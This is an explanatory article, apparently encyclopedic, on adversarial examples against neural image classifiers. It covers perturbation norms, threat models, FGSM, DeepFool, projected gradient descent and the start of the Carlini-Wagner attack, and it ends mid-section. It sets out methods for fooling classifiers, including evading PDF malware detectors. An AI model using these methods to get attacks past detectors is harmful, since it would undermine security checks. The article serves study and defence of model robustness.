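# Adversarial examples and adversarial reprogramming of neural networks

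## What an adversarial example is and how its strength is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Spammers were already making them by 2004, adding innocent words to their messages to fool email filters, but most of the research since 2013 concerns neural networks that classify images by giving each one a label from a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts a person can hardly see, after which the network labelled the photographs "ostrich". They named these altered images "adversarial examples".

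The change to the image is called the perturbation, written δ. The attacker adds δ to the original image x and submits x + δ, without changing the network's parameters. A perturbation can also be a single fixed pattern that makes the network mislabel most images, or a much larger pattern that makes it perform a new task.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a grey-scale image as a grid of brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1, and write the grid as one long list of numbers, called a vector. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Images from the larger collection ImageNet are commonly 224 by 224 pixels, which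 gives vectors of 150,528 numbers.

From this vector the network computes one score for each label. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, so the network classifies the photograph as "cat". If a perturbation changes the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the probabilities become 37%, 50% and 12%, and the network classifies the photograph as "dog".

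The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on an image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In the example, it rises from 0.42 to 0.99.

The loss depends on the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and also on the pixels, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the weight gradient: the image stays put, and the training procedure nudges the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker does the reverse, keeping the weights as they are and nudging the pixels so that the loss rises. For that the attacker needs the input gradient, which holds one number per pixel value. If that number is 3 for some pixel, then brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law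 and Human-Alignment Studies*, put both optimisations into one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the network, y for the correct label, L for the loss and 𝔼 for an average over images. The attacker looks for the inner maximum, and the defender looks for the outer minimum by training the network on the attacker's images, which is called adversarial training.

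### How large is a perturbation?

The condition under the maximum limits the size of δ, and size needs a definition. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three measures in wide use, all of them known as norms:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the square root.
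- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value.

In a four-pixel greyscale image, the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and an L∞ norm of 0.04. Spreading the change evenly, as (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025), leaves L2 at 0.05 but raises L0 to 4 and lowers L∞ to 0.025. Which perturbation is smaller depends on the norm, so a claim about size means little unless the norm is specified.

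The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. For CIFAR-10 the most common choice is an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. On the original 0–255 scale, every value may move by up to 8. A pixel at brightness 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a pixel at 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. L∞ doesn't limit how many values change, so many small changes can add up to a large L2 norm. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces an L2 norm of about 1.74, while changing one grayscale pixel from black to white produces an L2 norm of 1. Some papers state budgets on the 0–255 scale, so "ε = 8" and "ε = 8/255" can be the same budget.

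One can also look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues defined the problem as finding the δ with the smallest L2 norm that produces a chosen label while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept both the worst loss within a given budget and the average smallest distance to an error as measures.

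### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

Attackers can aim for different kinds of error. Someone trying to get a malicious program past a malware detector needs the detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector labels a harmless program malicious. The table lists the four aims that matter for image classifiers. In all four, the attacker leaves the network's weights unchanged.

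| Goal | Also held fixed | What the attacker optimises | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label (untargeted attack) | One image and its correct label | A perturbation for that image, within the budget | The network gives any label except the correct one |
| A chosen wrong label (targeted attack) | One image and a target label picked in advance | A perturbation for that image, within the budget | The network gives the target label |
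| Wrong labels on most inputs (universal perturbation) | A set of sample images | One perturbation for all images, within the budget | The label changes on most images, including new ones |
| A new task (adversarial reprogramming) | Examples of the new task, and a label mapping that translates the network's labels into the new task's labels | One pattern added to every input (the adversarial program), which need not be small | The translated labels are correct answers to the new task |

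A targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one, because every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can run an untargeted attack by trying every wrong label as a target and keeping the result closest to the original input.

Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute input gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the top label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access for partial knowledge and no-box access for an attacker who cannot query the model. Withholding the weights gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute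 network on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and try the resulting images on the target. Researchers call it transfer when a perturbation made for one model works against another.

Most evaluations assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Another reason is that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that really holds against white-box attacks also holds against black-box attacks, though the reverse does not follow.

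### Fooling rate and robust accuracy

The literature mostly uses two measures of success, which are easy to confuse. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The change is measured against the network's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

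Imagine ten images, eight of which the network labels correctly. An attacker adds the same perturbation to all ten:

| Images | Answer before | Answer after | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Correct | Correct | No |
| 5 to 8 | Correct | Wrong | Yes |
| 9 | Wrong | Correct | Yes |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | Yes |

Six labels changed, so the fooling rate is 60%. Accuracy fell by only 30 percentage points, from 80% to 50%. Image 9 counts towards the fooling rate even though the perturbation corrected the network's mistake, and image 10 counts even though its label changed from one wrong label to another.

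Robust accuracy is stricter than either. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define it as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. A perturbation of zero counts, so the network must also label the original image correctly, and image 9 fails. Only images 1 to 4 might pass, and we know only that the network labels them correctly under one particular perturbation, so this network's robust accuracy is at most 40%.

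Any robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is an upper bound, and the true figure may well be lower, because nobody can check every perturbation. When changes are limited to 8/255, most values in a CIFAR-10 image have 17 possible settings, which gives about 10^3,780 candidate images around a single photograph. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Evaluators therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that survive. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better attack may exist.

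A model's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attack is used. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy is about 1% higher under a common 40-step gradient attack than under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. That difference is too small to matter, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported. They also suggest checking whether a defence scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, for example against white-box than against black-box attacks. If it does, the stronger attack was badly run, because the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one.

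A mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label gives a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy. Such proofs are much harder to obtain.

### Small to a norm, small to a person

All of this assumes that if the norm of a change is small, a person would still give the image the same label. Szegedy and colleagues stated this assumption openly, writing that tiny changes "do not normally change the underlying class". This is usually true, but a person may label an image differently after a small change or keep the same label after a large one.

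A change can have a large norm and still not affect the correct answer. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, but wherever a black line on white paper moves, pixel values change by the full range from 0 to 1, about 32 times the usual budget.

In the opposite case, a change that measures as small alters what people see in the image, which is a bigger problem for the measurements. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a "3" from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. They then took a network with a proof that it labels 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in L∞, and altered digits within that limit until people read them differently. The network agreed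 with human labellers on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer even when the image had come to show a different digit.

Even a budget of 8/255, which is far smaller than 0.4, may allow changes that make an image's original label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues started with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and checked the 2,629 that fooled their best network after AutoAttack had altered them within 8/255. They judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The judges were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain. The network was also unusually robust, and perturbations made against robust networks are more likely to mislead people too.

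People can often see a perturbation and still recognise the object in the image, so visibility is a separate question. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to identify which bird photographs had been altered. They spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time and mostly missed the smallest ones, of 1/255. Unlike casual viewers, they had seen examples and were looking for changes. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares perturbations of 8/255 with everyday edits, using a software measure of visual difference. The perturbations scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. "Imperceptible", a common term in this literature, is too strong for perturbations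 of 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image without the network, by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but keep them because they are exact. They add that a network which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

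## The discovery and the linear explanation, 2013 to 2015

The spam filters of 2004 were linear classifiers. They multiplied each feature of a message (say, how often a word occurs) by a fixed weight, added up the results, and labeled the message spam if the total was above a threshold. Spammers could lower the total by adding innocent words or misspelling words with high weights. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on such attacks to papers on spam filtering from 2004 and 2005, and they object to histories that begin with neural networks in 2014.

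Those early attacks worked on linear classifiers and one related family. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper put online four years later, used gradients to attack a much wider range. The attacker starts with a malicious file, computes how the classifier's score changes with each feature, and changes the features to lower the score while staying within a set distance of the original. The paper tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, which count keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing content may corrupt the file. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear detector classified almost every malicious file as harmless. An attacker with only 100 sample files on which to train a substitute detector did nearly as well. Neural networks were harder to evade, because their scores were almost flat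 in many places and gradient descent stalled. The attack worked better against them when it also made each file more similar to known harmless ones.

Earlier attacks did not need invisible changes, since a malicious PDF, for example, only has to keep working. Szegedy and colleagues attacked networks that were then among the best at recognising photographs, using changes people could hardly see. They also found that some of the altered images fooled networks that had not been used to make them.

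### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the network give a chosen wrong label *l*:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

Here f(x + δ) is the label the network gives, and m is the number of pixel values. The condition on the label is awkward to work with, because a label jumps from one value to another and so provides no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced it with the loss for label *l*, which falls as the network becomes more confident of *l*:

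$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation. If c is very high, the best choice is δ = 0 and the label stays correct. If c is very low, size hardly counts, and the solution produces *l* with a larger change than necessary. So the procedure solves the problem for a series of values of c, which is the line search, and looks for the point where the perturbation only just produces *l*. (The paper describes this as finding the minimum c. With c multiplying the size term, though, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still works.)

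For each value of c they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, in a version that keeps pixel values within their allowed range. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), this would find the true minimum. Network losses aren't convex, so a smaller perturbation than the one it found may exist.

They ran the attack on AlexNet, the network that had transformed the ImageNet competition in 2012, and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million YouTube images. They also attacked small networks and linear classifiers for MNIST digits. On every network, they found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They measured the size of a perturbation as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was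 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. The small MNIST networks needed between 0.058 and 0.086, or about 15 to 22 steps. Random noise was far less effective. Noise of size 1 made the digits hard for a person to read but still left accuracy at 51%, while tailored perturbations of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

Part of the reason may be that each layer can amplify changes passed on by the one before. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a difference between two inputs. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, so a tiny change to the input could in principle become an enormous change in the output. The paper stresses that these are upper bounds. A large bound doesn't prove that any such change exists.

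The most surprising result concerned other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three networks. Network A had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned from the first half. Network B learned from the same half but had layers of 123 and 456 units. Network C had the same layers as A and learned from the other half. They then made adversarial examples for A and gave them to B and C:

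| Change to the test digits | Size | Errors by B (other layers, same data) | Errors by C (same layers, other data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbations made for A | 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Perturbations made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |

At their original size, the perturbations had little effect on network C. When they were enlarged by about two thirds, C misclassified 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. The experiment covered only small networks on one easy dataset, but it showed that the errors are not just accidents of one network's training.

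### Pockets in input space

To explain why a network that labels new photographs correctly can fail on copies that look identical, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of input space. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains an example from one, yet so densely scattered that one lies next to nearly every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number picked at random is almost certainly irrational.

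Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison with rational numbers into a working classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative and gives the wrong answer whenever the number is rational. It classifies a randomly drawn number correctly with probability 1, yet every such number has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. The idea is therefore coherent, but Tanay and Griffin point out that the analogy provides no mechanism by which training would produce such a rule.

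The pocket account also fits the evidence badly. It does not explain why networks A and C, which learned from different digits, should have pockets in the same places. Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples even for linear classifiers, whose flat boundaries cannot form scattered pockets.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a related idea, that each network has its own quirks and averaging several networks would remove them. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and combined them, but an attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of MNIST test digits.

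### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear, where earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is the weighted sum of the pixels, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$ Adding a perturbation changes the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

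A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. Changing one value moves the score by at most 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 values so that they move the score in the same direction moves it by 0.96. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out. A sum of n random signs typically has size √n, so the score moves by only about 0.017. The aligned perturbation is therefore stronger by a factor of √3072, or about 55, although both perturbations are the same size in L∞ and in L2. An image whose score is 0.5 above the threshold would change label under an aligned perturbation that lowers the score, and would almost certainly keep its label under a random one.

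With the same weights and budget, the gap widens as images grow:

| Pixel values | Aligned changes | Random signs (typical) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.25 | 0.009 | 28 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 0.017 | 55 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 47 | 0.12 | 388 |

Dimension matters because aligned changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs, while random changes add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved a matching result for distances. To change the output of a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly.

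### The fast gradient sign method

Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers make them nearly so, because such networks are easier to train. A common type of unit passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network made of such units is linear in pieces. If the loss is also close to linear near an image, the attack on a linear classifier should carry over. Near x, the loss is approximately

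$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$$

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The attacker wants the largest rise in loss within the budget. The input gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same term-by-term reasoning gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. For example, if an image has three pixels with input gradients of 3, −0.5 and 0.02, and the budget is 0.01, the method changes the pixels by 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0352. The perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradient, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. The method computes only one gradient, whereas the L-BFGS attack computes many for each value of c. The result is exact for a linear classifier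 with two labels, but for a network it is only as good as the linear approximation.

In the paper's best-known illustration, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After Goodfellow and colleagues added a perturbation with ε = 0.007, the classifier labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

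Across the MNIST test set, with a budget of 0.25, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. This budget is about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the change is easy to see, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them without difficulty.

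A single step works so often that it is evidence the loss keeps rising in roughly the same direction over the distances involved. Goodfellow and colleagues also checked this directly by moving one digit along its gradient-sign direction and recording the network's score for each of the ten labels. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. An attacker therefore needs to find the right direction and move far enough along it, but doesn't have to hit a small, isolated region of inputs.

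This gave them an explanation for the errors that networks share. If two networks learn similar weights from similar data, a direction that raises the loss of one will probably raise the loss of the other. They tested this by giving adversarial examples made for a maxout network to two simpler models, a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. When both the maxout network and the simpler model were wrong, the linear model gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour seems to explain a good part of this agreement, though they acknowledged that it does not explain all of it. Later researchers used shared errors as a practical method of attack.

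### Is linearity enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin raised two objections to this, both of which have merit.

They argued, first, that the calculation leaves out the score of the original image. If the weights and pixels keep the same typical values as images grow, that score also grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A perturbation changes the score more in a larger image, but it also has to change it more to alter the classification. They trained linear classifiers to tell a "3" from a "7", once on the usual 28 × 28 images and once on copies enlarged to 200 × 200 with a little noise added. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel, that is a root-mean-square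 change of 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels. The result may not hold for photographs that contain more detail, because enlarging a picture only adds pixels, but it does show that a higher dimension need not make a classifier easier to fool.

The second objection is that a linear classifier can have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin generated images of 100 × 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black past mid-grey towards white, and by then a person would also hesitate over the label or change it. The smallest change that fools this linear classifier is therefore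 plainly visible, even though the classifier has 10,000 inputs.

Tanay and Griffin argue that this classifier differs from a vulnerable one in the angle of its boundary. Photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, and they hardly vary along many directions in that space. A boundary can tilt steeply along one of those directions without mislabelling any real photograph, but it then passes very close to all of them.

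For example, suppose every image has two measurements, a and b. One class has a = −1, the other has a = 1, and b is 0 in every image. A classifier with the score a makes no errors, and to fool it an attacker has to move an image by a distance of 1, to the midpoint between the classes. A classifier with the score a + 20b also makes no errors, because b is always 0, but the image at a = 1, b = 0 is only 1/√401, or about 0.05, from its boundary. The attacker can cross this boundary by changing b and leaving a almost unchanged, so the image still clearly belongs to its original class.

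Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let w be the classifier's weights, w̄ the weights of the true rule, and α the angle between them. An image x that the classifier labels correctly has an adversarial example whenever

$$\frac{|\bar w\cdot x|}{\|\bar w\|} \;>\; \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}\,|\cos\alpha|$$

The left side is the image's distance from the true boundary, and the first factor on the right is its distance from the classifier's boundary. In the example with a + 20b, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.0025. The condition does not include the number of inputs. The classifier's boundary must also be close to the image for the adversarial example to be close to it.

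Tilting the boundary barely affects accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculated a case in which the data's variance is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of images. They traced the tilt to overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training data. They trained classifiers to tell a "3" from a "7" with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting, and compared each with a simple classifier that picks the class whose average image is nearer. The angle between the two boundaries was about 5% of a right angle under strong regularisation and 92% under weak regularisation. The weakly regularised classifiers had weights that looked like random noise, and much smaller perturbations fooled them.

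From this they conjectured that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of the same tilt, also caused by overfitting. This remained a guess, because their experiments covered only linear classifiers. The shared errors are also difficult to explain this way, since a network that had merely fitted accidents of its own training digits should not fail on examples made for a network trained on different digits. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers some indirect support for the tilt itself. It found that when networks train on stronger adversarial examples, later attacks on them stay closer to the real data. This would be expected if such training straightens the boundary, though the paper also presents that link as a conjecture.

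Much of the linear account withstands these objections. The comparison between aligned and random changes doesn't depend on the size of the original score, so it still explains why networks that tolerate heavy noise fail under a much smaller tailored perturbation. The fast gradient sign method also works on many kinds of networks, whatever the ultimate cause of their vulnerability. But the objections do refute the claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient, because together they don't determine which classifiers are vulnerable or how small a perturbation will fool them.

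The evidence that linearity causes the errors themselves is also mixed. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained networks on MNIST with different penalties on large weights, to weaken their linear response, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The penalty clearly affected the networks' confidence under attack but had no consistent effect on how often they were wrong. But smaller weights don't make a network less linear, so this was a rather indirect test. Neither side had explained why networks trained on ordinary photographs rely on directions that people barely notice, and from 2018 researchers proposed several competing answers.

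## Untargeted and targeted attacks, 2015 to 2017

In the first well-known attack on image networks, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image that produced it. The second, the fast gradient sign method, was untargeted and increased the loss on the correct label to cause any error. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers built stronger attacks of both kinds. They found that targeted attacks need larger perturbations than untargeted ones and are much harder to carry out on a network the attacker can't inspect.

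### One change of sign

Let y be the correct label, t the label the attacker wants, and ε the budget. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

A targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen label:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,t)$$

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned each objective into a small step that the attacker repeats. With a step size of α, the two versions are

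$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

The targeted step changes the plus sign in the untargeted step to a minus sign and replaces the correct label with the target label. In the earlier example, the network gave the cat photograph probabilities of 66% for "cat", 24% for "dog" and 10% for "ship". An untargeted attack raises the loss on "cat" from 0.42 and will probably make the network classify the photograph as "dog". An attacker who wants "ship" has to lower the loss on "ship" from 2.30.

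ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many of them for similar things, so untargeted attacks often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and his co-authors therefore used a targeted version that aimed for the label the network considered least likely for the image, which might make the network mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

### What a target costs

A classifier with two inputs and three labels is enough to show why a target costs more. Its scores are

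$$A = 1 + x_1, \qquad B = 0.6 - x_1, \qquad C = x_2$$

and the input starts at (0, 0), where A wins.

| Point | A | B | C | Label | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | A | 0 |
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | A and B tie | 0.2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | B | 0.71 |
| (−0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | All three tie | 0.82 |

An attacker who will accept any error can move the input left by just over 0.2, which changes its class to B. An attacker who wants C must reach a point where C scores higher than both A and B, and the nearest such points are next to (−0.2, 0.8), about 0.82 away. The boundary between A and C is closer, with its nearest point at (−0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71, but moving left also raises B's score, which at that point is 1.1 and higher than the other two.

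The size of the perturbation needed therefore depends on the target. It is 0.2 for B and 0.82 for C. It also depends on how many labels there are. If the classifier had no label B, the untargeted attack and the attack aimed at C would both need a perturbation of 0.71. Adding B lowers this to 0.2 for the untargeted attack and raises it to 0.82 for the attack aimed at C. More generally, if the other scores stay the same, a new label can reduce the perturbation an untargeted attack needs but never increase it. A targeted attack may need a larger perturbation, because the target's score must also exceed the new label's.

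### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. If the current label is a and a rival label is k, the distance to the boundary between them is

$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x)-f_a(x)|}{\|w_k-w_a\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the current class's score and the other class's score, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which moving the input can shrink that gap. In the example, B has a gap of 0.4 and a rate of 2, so its ratio is 0.2. C has a gap of 1 and a rate of √2, so its ratio is 0.71. DeepFool chooses B because its ratio is smaller, and moves the input straight to B's boundary.

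A network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool repeats the calculation. It computes the scores and their gradients at the current image, treats the network as linear there, and moves to the nearest boundary of this linear approximation. It repeats these steps from the new image until the label changes. At the end it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%, because the procedure tends to stop exactly on a boundary.

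On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favors DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method limits L∞ rather than L2. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were almost the same size as those of L-BFGS (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

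Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that DeepFool finds the true minimum. DeepFool also has no targeted version (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016). The three-label example suggests why a simple adaptation would fail. A search that considered only the boundary between A and C would stop at (−0.5, 0.5), where the label is B.

### Projected gradient descent

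DeepFool decides for itself how far to go. Most evaluations instead set a budget and ask how much damage an attacker can do within it. For this, the usual method is projected gradient descent, which Kurakin and colleagues had introduced in a basic form. The untargeted update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 120, the budget is 8, and each step changes it by 2. If the gradient keeps its sign, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel turns round, which the single-step fast gradient sign method can't do. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) measured the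 difference on ImageNet. A single step caused errors on 63% to 69% of images for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, while repeated steps towards the least likely label caused errors on more than 99%.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running the search from random points within the budget, 100,000 times for each of five images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that all 100,000 runs might have missed a sharp, isolated peak in the loss. The conjecture helped make the method a standard, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as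 the standard benchmark attack.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the original question of the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Their L2 attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ 0\Big)$$

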